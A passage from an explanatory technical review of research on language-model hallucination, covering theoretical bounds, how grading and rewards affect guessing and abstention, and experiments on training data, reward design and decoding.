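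Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could easily build a system that never hallucinates. It would use a calculator and a table of questions and answers to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it would answer "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, under which "I don't know" is a wrong output whenever f prescribes something else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer is false in some possible world. Because an abstention is not a falsehood, the system Kalai and colleagues describe is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

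The table is reliable but nearly useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) accepts that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, and studies the trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. This trade-off is a more useful subject for theory than whether hallucination is inevitable, because developers can choose how much coverage to give up.

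Even if a model never abstains, it may err on infinitely many questions that users rarely ask. Suppose a model errs on every whole number from 20 upwards, and a user asks about each whole number i with a probability of ½ to the power i + 1. The model then errs less than once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that for any truth and any fixed distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, although the errors that Xu and colleagues found remain. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not diagonalization.

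Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a "Rote Memorizer", a program that stores the training answers to all sufficiently short questions and returns an empty string for anything else. The program is impractical because its training data must include nearly every short question. The 26 letters and the space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, whereas developers train models on trillions of tokens. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no algorithm could work with much less data in the worst case, although the patterns in real language should reduce the amount needed.

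Their result is compatible with the singleton bound, because as the training data approaches completeness, the singleton rate falls towards zero and the bound no longer guarantees errors. The disagreement is about how soon that could happen. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows, because larger datasets keep adding new rare items. More data may therefore reduce hallucination about obscure facts only slowly.

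### Why guessing is the best strategy under binary grading

The proof about incentives concerns binary grading, where every abstention scores 0 and at least one other response scores 1. A test-taker may not know which response is correct, but the probabilities of being correct sum to at least 1 across all possible responses. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the best strategy is never to abstain. The proof assumes that the question has a correct answer. If it has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

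Penalties for errors change this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A test-taker who has a probability c of being right expects c − (1 − c) × L points from answering. This is more than zero only if c is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The table shows what this means for a model that is 30 percent sure of its best answer.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if more confident than (t) | Expected score if the model answers | Best choice |
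|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75 percent threshold as 2, a misprint for 3. Instead of penalizing errors, a grader can give t points for an abstention and nothing for an error, which leads to the same choices. For example, if an abstention gets half a point, the model in the table should still abstain, because answering scores only 0.3 points on average.

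Kalai and colleagues favour open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors, because a model can then answer more freely when the penalty is low and more cautiously when it is high. One model could therefore be the best at every penalty. If graders hide the penalty, a model has to use a single level of caution, and which model ranks first depends on the penalty the graders chose.

The proof describes an ideal test-taker who knows the scoring rule and tries to maximize the score. It does not describe how reinforcement learning changes a model, or how much weight companies give to benchmarks when they choose between versions. It also shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not by how much. On 1,000 questions where a model is 30 percent sure, guessing should produce about 300 more correct answers than abstaining. On 1,000 unseen birthdays, it should produce fewer than three. Binary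 grading therefore strongly encourages guessing where a model has partial knowledge, but does so very little on birthdays, the example that Kalai and colleagues use most.

The proof also does not show that today's assistants learned to guess because of benchmarks. According to the pretraining argument, a calibrated base model answers about as often as the people who wrote its training text, even before anyone grades it. An assistant might keep answering that often because post-training gave it too few examples of abstention. Kalai and colleagues mostly make the more cautious claim that grading helps hallucinations persist. The proof is consistent with that claim but does not establish it.

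## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Since 2025, several groups have trained models that differ only in their training data or only in their reward. Most were small open models that answer short factual questions. The groups found that changing either factor can raise or lower the hallucination rate considerably. This doesn't establish that either factor caused the hallucinations of ChatGPT or Claude, because testing that would require retraining those models with only that factor changed.

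### How often a fact appears

The singleton bound implies that a calibrated model should hallucinate more when more of its training facts appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. Its training data came from 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied the records unequally, so that a few had many copies, and drew the training sample from the copies. By making the copying more or less unequal, they moved the singleton rate from near 0 to 100 percent. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and every false record counted as a hallucination.

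The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50 percent. It could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound because the models' calibration also worsened as singletons increased.

However, a bigram model sees only the previous item, so it can attach the year of one film to the director of another, much as a trigram model confuses "her mind" with "his mind". These errors come from a poor model and would occur even if every fact appeared many times. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but showed the same relationship, so the bigram model's short memory cannot explain the whole trend.

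They then fine-tuned four transformers, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, all tiny by current standards. The training text was invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, home town and employer, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and hallucinated less. Differences in subject matter can't explain this, because the facts were invented. But the number of training examples was fixed, so datasets with more repetition contained fewer distinct biographies, and some of the improvement may come from having fewer facts to learn. Fine-tuning on 10,000 short texts also only roughly approximates pretraining on trillions of words.

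The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a model with worse calibration may hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this too, by making the bigram model overconfident about part of its data. They counted every pair of neighbouring items in some of the training records one extra time. In some cases, doing this for 312 records, about 6 percent of the data, halved the hallucination rate. When they gave every record an extra count, the relative frequencies were the same as before and the rate returned to its original level, so the reduction came from counting some records more than others.

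The transformers behaved less consistently. Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of 27.65 percent, normally for two-thirds of the run and then with 5 percent of the biographies repeated ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent, while errors on direct questions, such as the birthday of a named person, stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent, and repetition at both the start and the end had little effect on any model. The bound does not predict these differences because it sets only a minimum for the hallucination rate.

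Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model write the repeated facts more often and uncertain ones less often. If so, the model avoids falsehoods partly by writing about different facts. This helps when the topic is open, as it was in these tests, but not when a user asks for a particular birthday that the training data mentions once.

Lowering the singleton rate may also make models worse at finding new scientific results. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects on gene activity. They tested the models on results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which the models could not have seen. Models trained with more singletons found more of the true results. This held in two model families,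 and the variety of the training data could not explain it.

Their theory is that singletons lead a model to write things it has never seen, and that the subject determines how many of those things are true. The model should produce about one hallucination for each discovery in a field where half of the plausible conjectures are true, and about four where a fifth are true. Unseen birthdays are the worst case, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. So the singleton rate seems to affect how often a model goes beyond its data, and the training account's other factor, whether the facts follow a pattern, seems to affect how often it is wrong when it does.

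### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers can also cause hallucinations. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on question sets with different shares of facts that were new to the model. The models learned the new facts slowly and hallucinated more as they learned them. The finding influenced later practice. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) write that fine-tuning can improve factuality if developers avoid training on facts the model did not absorb in pretraining.

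In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the correct answers to questions from the CRAG benchmark, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. When the model had to answer from memory, its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 75.2 percent after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest another cause of hallucination, which is that training on answers the model does not know encourages it to go beyond its knowledge.

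The lack of abstentions in the training examples explains their own figures at least as well. The model abstained on 14.8 percent of the questions before fine-tuning and on none afterwards. This drop in abstentions accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in wrong answers, and a drop in correct answers accounts for the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the drop in abstentions accounts for nearly all of the increase. A model fine-tuned only on examples with answers may learn to always answer, whether or not the facts in the examples are new to it.

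Fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain. In a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the right answer with "I don't know". The Llama model then abstained on almost half of the test questions. The method changed only the training examples and used no reward. This supports the training account of why a model answers rather than abstains, which is usually explained by the incentive account.

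However, the training also made the model abstain on questions it could answer before. In a version of the experiment that gave the model retrieved documents, R-Tuning on CRAG questions made it abstain on 91.3 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises. Its share of correct solutions fell from 83.0 to 2.4 percent.

### Rewarding abstention

Most experiments with rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

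Suppose the model answers a question about a birthday twice, once with "I don't know" and once with a wrong date. The binary reward in TruthRL is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Both responses get −1, which is also their average, so the model learns nothing from them. A three-way reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average is now −0.5. The abstention becomes more probable because its reward is above the average, and the wrong date becomes less probable because its reward is below it.

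If the second response had been the correct date, the abstention would have scored below average under either reward. The three-way reward therefore discourages abstention on questions that the model can answer and encourages it on questions where every attempt fails, while the binary reward can only discourage it.

The table shows how each kind of training affected the Llama model's answers from memory. The figures are averages over the four question sets, and the abstention rates are what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

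| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown answers (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward produced more correct answers and more falsehoods, because the model stopped abstaining. This is direct evidence for the incentive account's central claim that grading can turn admissions of ignorance into guesses. The three-way reward removed more than half of the falsehoods and lowered the share of correct answers by about one percentage point. With it, the model abstained about as often as with R-Tuning but chose much better when to abstain.

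Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping everything else the same. On CRAG questions with retrieved documents, the model abstained on 15.4 percent of questions when an abstention earned −0.5, on 24.0 percent when it earned 0, and on 33.7 percent when it earned 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 and then to 15.8 percent. These steady changes are hard to explain except as an effect of the reward.

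The experiment cannot show whether the Llama model first learned to guess from a similar reward, from fine-tuning examples or from its pretraining text. Meta had already pretrained and post-trained the model before Wei and colleagues used it, and by then it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models differ widely in how strongly they respond to rewards for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The penalty for a wrong answer stayed at 1 point, and the table shows how the results changed with the reward for abstaining.

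| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The same reward made Qwen moderately cautious but made Granite refuse every question. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between the models is much larger.

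On open-ended mathematics problems, a reward for abstaining did not make Granite abstain more often. It had abstained on only 0.03 percent of the problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and afterwards it abstained on none. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model before training it with the reward, replacing the right answer with "I don't know" in a random 30 percent of the fine-tuning examples. With this fine-tuning and a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39 percent of the problems. The effect of grading therefore depends on the earlier training data and on what the model happens to generate.

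#### Whether models abstain on the right questions

A reward for abstention can reduce falsehoods without losing many correct answers only if the model has a usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of such a sign. They trained Qwen3-8B with a different kind of binary reward. A second language model compared each response with documents retrieved from the web, and the response earned 1 if it didn't contradict the documents and 0 if it did. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a correct answer.

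A model that refused every request would have earned the full reward. Chen and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, as is common in reinforcement learning. To earn a high reward while keeping the penalty low, a model should keep the answers that are probably right and replace the others. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model learned to write very short and uninformative responses to open-ended requests.

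With a suitable penalty, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by only about 2 percentage points, whereas choosing the additional abstentions at random would have lowered it by about 10.

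Chen and colleagues also tested what the model could answer when the prompt did not allow abstention. It got 20.2 percent right before training and 20.6 percent after. The number of facts it could recall had therefore hardly changed, and it produced fewer falsehoods because it guessed less often. Few other experiments separate recall from guessing so clearly. The test also shows a limit of the incentive account, since rewards of this kind did not teach the model the other four-fifths of the answers.

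Granite did worse. After the random fine-tuning that Jha and colleagues used, followed by training with a reward of −0.25, it abstained on 21 percent of the medical questions but was right on only 49 percent of those it answered, compared with 48 percent before any training. It had become more cautious but hardly any better at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Whether grading can reduce hallucination efficiently seems to depend on the model and on how it learns to abstain.

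Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding Qwen3-8B for overall quality, which another language model rated. In longer texts, the share of false claims rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent. The effect is small, but it resembles the effect that supporters of the incentive account suspect ordinary post-training has, since the reward there often reflects how good a response looks. With the reward for avoiding contradictions, the model wrote shorter biographies, averaging 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

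### When penalties teach a model to refuse everything

A model in training, unlike the ideal test-taker in the proof about grading, has to learn from its own attempts how to score well, and it can learn a poor strategy. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the three-way reward to train the same Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. In the run with the smallest batches of questions, the model soon abstained on every question.

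Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, the most common kind of group with an abstention contains only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstaining always earns more than the group's average. Thousands of these groups push the model towards abstention before it finds the right answers it could give. Once every response in every group is "I don't know", all rewards are equal and learning stops.

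The paper is named after its remedy, which uses each group of responses to test whether the model knows the answer. Abstaining earns −1 if at least one response in the group is correct and 1 if none is. In a first stage, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, so for those questions, groups that contain only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. The table compares the results on NaturalQuestions.

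| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gave more correct answers than the three-way reward and only a few more wrong ones. The binary reward produced by far the most correct answers, so companies that choose models by accuracy alone would have good reason to prefer it. Here it also reduced wrong answers, which it did not do in Wei and colleagues' experiments without retrieval. This is because Llama rarely abstained on NaturalQuestions before training, and it gained many correct answers.

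Gao and colleagues also tried using only the binary reward in the first stage. The model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this, even though it would have rewarded abstentions. Changing the grading late may therefore fail because earlier grading has left no abstentions to reward.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how error penalties can make learning collapse. Suppose a model answers a question with probability p, and training adjusts p through an internal number v, which is higher when the model is more willing to answer. Let m be the average score for answering, after penalties for errors. In the simplest case, where each question has its own v, training changes v in proportion to

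p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the value in the original model and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. If answering loses points, m is negative and v falls. The second term should pull v back, but the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand. As the model approaches total refusal, the reward and the restoring force fade together.

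If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, since v would fall for hard questions and rise for easy ones. But a model uses much of the same computation for all questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. Once it rarely answers, it has few chances to learn that answering easy questions would earn points. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

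Che and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong. On 500 separate easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. The model had not forgotten the answers, because it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control experiment, they cancelled the rewards for the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse.

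The researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing. Ordinary training may be less likely to cause this collapse. A larger model with 7 billion parameters was run only once. It also collapsed within ten steps, but it began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps.

The same analysis may explain why Gao and colleagues saw a collapse and Wei and colleagues did not. Before training, the Llama model answered 38.7 percent of NaturalQuestions correctly and 55.3 percent wrongly, so with a penalty of 1, answering everything lost points. On CRAG with retrieved documents, it was right slightly more often than wrong. Che and colleagues suggest that the data in TruthRL probably did not meet the condition for collapse. If so, the effect of a reward depends on how much the model knows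 about the training questions, and an experiment on grading cannot be interpreted without information about the data.

GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for errors, because it divides the differences between rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose that seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 puts the wrong answer nine times as far below the abstentions, but it also makes the spread nine times as large, so the model receives the same signal. When answers are this rare, the model learns as if every penalty were 1, so a developer who sets the penalty to 9 to get answers only above 90 percent confidence is training for a threshold of 50 percent.

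In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to the 50 percent threshold for a different reason, which is that the three-way reward applies it to every question regardless of difficulty. They raise the reward for abstaining when most attempts in the group fail and lower it when most succeed. Their method did better than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

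Che and colleagues propose a more radical change in which the model answers every question during training and reports its confidence. It earns points both for correct answers and for accurate confidence. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it. With this method, the share of questions that the smaller Qwen model answered rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A separate component estimated the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether the method would work with confidence that the model states in words.

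### Stating the scoring rule in the question

An open rubric changes the incentives without retraining by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a consistency check. They compared each model with a version that used the check. That version answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

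| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

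The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a company that selects by accuracy would reject the check every time. This is the clearest demonstration so far of how a leaderboard could preserve hallucinations without affecting training. It shows only what could happen, because the trial includes no data on how companies actually weigh accuracy against errors.

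With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Stating the rule matters more when there is no penalty, where the check went from harmful to slightly helpful. But Kalai and colleagues also changed the check in that case. Because the prompt told the models never to abstain, the revised check selected the better of the two answers. The small gains therefore come from a second attempt at the question, not from a technique that helps models abstain when they lack the answer.

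Comparing the scores without the check is a simpler test of whether models respond to incentives. When the prompt stated the penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models' training was the same in both conditions, so these gains came from information in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to the opposite incentive, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. This suggests that it had been withholding many answers it could have guessed, even though binary grading would have rewarded guessing.

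The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. To score at least zero at a penalty of 9, a model has to be right on at least 90 percent of the questions it answers, so each model was still answering many questions on which it was less reliable than that. The scoring rule in the prompt gave the models no incentive to guess on those questions. Either they could not tell which answers were doubtful, or they had some sign of doubt and did not act on it as the rule required. We cannot tell which from the scores alone.

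## Experiments that keep the model fixed and examine how it generates

The most direct tests of the generation account change how a trained model picks each word, or intervene in a text as the model writes it. The randomness of word choice and the model's commitment to its earlier words need separate tests, because greedy decoding removes only the randomness.

### Randomness in the choice of words

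In 2022, Lee and colleagues studied randomness in text generation. They gave base models an opening sentence and compared each continuation with Wikipedia, mainly by measuring the share of names that did not appear in the relevant article. This measure counts some true names as errors, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's judgement of 200 continuations.

When the opening sentence was true, the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, got 33.3 percent of names wrong under nucleus sampling and 20.9 percent wrong under greedy decoding. The four smaller models also got fewer names wrong under greedy decoding. However, about 16 percent of the largest model's greedy continuations ended in repetition. After a sentence about lung cancer, for example, it repeatedly wrote the same estimate of new cases.

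Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, where almost anything could still turn out true. For example, a sentence that begins "Samuel Witwer's father is" becomes false only when the model adds "a Lutheran minister". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, starts each sentence with a nucleus threshold of 90 percent and lowers it by a tenth of its current value at every word, down to a floor such as 30 percent. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this removed most of the difference in factual errors between nucleus sampling and greedy decoding, with much less repetition than greedy decoding.

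The errors that remain under greedy decoding cannot be due to chance. The largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both are novelists, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate names that appear in similar contexts. They tested a remedy by training the smaller model further on Wikipedia with the article's title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence about "he" also named the person. The model learned only from the second half of each sentence, where the facts usually are. The table shows the share of wrong names for each combination of training and decoding.

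| Model | Nucleus sampling | Factual-nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| After the additional training | 31.6% | 23.6% |

Training had about twice the effect of decoding here, and their combined effect was close to the sum of the two. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, without the titles and the focus on second halves, made almost no difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that either training or decoding is the whole cause.

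Later work confirmed that more random sampling makes text less factual. *REAL Sampling* (2024) reports that a lower nucleus threshold makes text more factual but less varied. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) had Pythia-12B, an open base model, complete lists of facts at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, but it produced more falsehoods and fewer true facts.

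Their experiments also show how much hallucination remains without randomness. They used greedy decoding and asked for 25 manga by an artist who does not exist, and for similar lists about other invented subjects. None of the Pythia models abstained, and the larger ones invented more titles than the smaller ones, which tended to repeat themselves instead.

### Commitment to earlier words

Zhang and colleagues, who described GPT-4's false factorization of 9677, built three sets of questions to study snowballing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered these questions wrongly and then supported the wrong answer with at least one more false claim. When asked about its false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as mistakes, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own.

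Snowballing explains the later errors but not the first one, such as GPT-4's opening "No" about 9677. The question sets also consist of problems these models often got wrong, so the percentages do not measure how common snowballing is in ordinary use.

Longer texts do tend to get worse as they go on. In the lists that Ivgi and colleagues collected, true facts usually came first, then false ones, then repetitions. Snowballing could produce this order, but the same order could appear if a model gives the correct answers it can produce and then runs out. The prompts asked for 25 answers to questions that had at most 15 (one asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five), so running out was inevitable.

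*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured whether one false claim makes the next more likely. The study took long answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and had a version of Claude check each claim by searching the web. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The factor stayed above 1 under greedy decoding, so the pattern does not depend on random word choice.

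The 8-billion-parameter model made false claims less often than the smallest model, whether the previous claim was true or false. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 50 and 80 percent after a false claim. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore true only in the relative sense that a false claim raised the larger model's error rate more.

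Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same subject. If a model has little information about a scientist's childhood, two claims in a row about that childhood may both be false, even if the first doesn't influence the second. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both true and false claims. It therefore can't come only from differences between easy and hard topics, but it could still come from differences between well-known and little-known parts of one topic.

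An intervention by Chakrabarti gives stronger evidence. Chakrabarti ran a second, more capable model alongside the first and compared their probabilities for each possible next word. Where the probabilities differed greatly, a decoding rule suppressed words for which the difference was unusually large or small, while keeping the average difference the same. This removed 35 to 74 percent of the false claims in the rest of the answer, in six models from three families.

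Because the average disagreement did not change, Chakrabarti argues that the improvement came from decoding rather than from closing a gap in knowledge. But the more capable model's probabilities determined which words the rule suppressed, so its knowledge could still have influenced the text. The experiment shows that different word choices early in an answer can prevent falsehoods later, but not that the smaller model could have made those choices alone.

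### Sampling the same prompt many times

Akarlar compared true and false continuations of the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not explain the results. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts ranged from arithmetic to false premises such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". Akarlar then used key phrases to classify the continuations as true, false or neither. On 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false. For example, the model correctly named the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw 3 times, but named Yangon, the former capital, 17 times.

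True and false continuations usually diverged at the first word. Akarlar treats this as a sign of early commitment, but it is partly due to how language models work. All samples start from the same probabilities, and once one contains "Yangon" and another "Naypyidaw", the model is predicting from different texts.

Activation patching can test whether that early difference decides the outcome. As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Akarlar recorded the activations from a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. Just after the first word, Akarlar replaced one layer's activations in one run with those from the other, then let the model continue writing.

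Putting activations from a false run into a true one made the result false in up to 87.5 percent of trials, while the opposite change made a false run true in at most 33.3 percent. Akarlar concludes from this asymmetry that hallucinations are easy to enter and hard to leave. Replacing activations at four successive steps corrected more runs than replacing them at one.

The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure is the best result among 28 layers and is based on 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. The two figures correspond to 21 successes in one direction and 8 in the other. Akarlar also gives different correction rates for the twentieth layer in different places: 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent.

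The 87.5 percent also lacks a suitable comparison. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again, only 10.4 percent of the continuations were true, so any disturbance might often have made a true run go wrong. Testing this would require restarting true runs after the first word without a patch and counting how many ended in a falsehood.

Another of Akarlar's measurements suggests that training contributes to hallucination. A simple statistical model predicted how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination, using Qwen's activations from before Qwen had written anything. The predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates, where 1 would be perfect. Sampling determines which continuation appears, but much of the risk is already present before Qwen starts writing, and it depends on how training shaped Qwen's representation of the prompt.

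However, the correlation comes mostly from differences between kinds of prompt. Prompts about invented things, such as "the Zilbermann constant in physics", nearly always led to falsehoods, while arithmetic prompts rarely did. Within each of the three largest categories, the predictions had no statistically significant relationship with the hallucination rate. The activations may therefore indicate that a question concerns something unfamiliar, but not which of two similar questions the model will get wrong.

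These results may not generalize far beyond Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar notes that larger models and those with more post-training may behave differently, and calls for at least 100 trials per condition. Only 4 of the 14 plain factual prompts produced both true and false continuations often enough to count as split, so even in this model, errors on simple facts may not usually come from an early fork.

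### Errors that return in sample after sample

If hallucinations came mainly from unlucky sampling, sampling again should often produce the correct answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox* on the errors models are most confident about. They argue that post-training is a primary cause of these errors.

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95 percent. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Each post-trained model made 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. Part of the increase came from the chat format of the prompts. In the three model families also tested without that format, the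 post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

They also followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through a publicly documented post-training sequence. The base model made 63 confident errors. After fine-tuning on example answers it made 258, and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models preferred, it made 621. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the number to 852. Confident correct answers also became more common, but errors rose from about 4 percent of confident answers in the base model to about 13 percent in the final model.

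The training account can explain the part of this increase that came from fine-tuning, and the incentive account can explain the part that came from the later steps. To test the role of preferences, Huang and colleagues limited how strongly DPO could favour one response over another. After eight passes through the preference data, a model trained with the limit made 35 percent fewer confident errors than one trained without it. After a single pass the difference was only 2 percent, so the limit matters mainly when developers train on the same preferences many times.

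Some of the paper's details are unreliable, because its tables give different counts for the same base models and conflict on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. All the tables show the large increase in confident errors from base to finished models.

Huang and colleagues then took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models and sampled each question ten times at several temperatures.

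| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same false answer / right answer | Qwen3-8B: same false answer / right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% / 1.2% | 96.1% / 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% / 3.8% | 86.8% / 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% / 7.1% | 72.3% / 5.9% |
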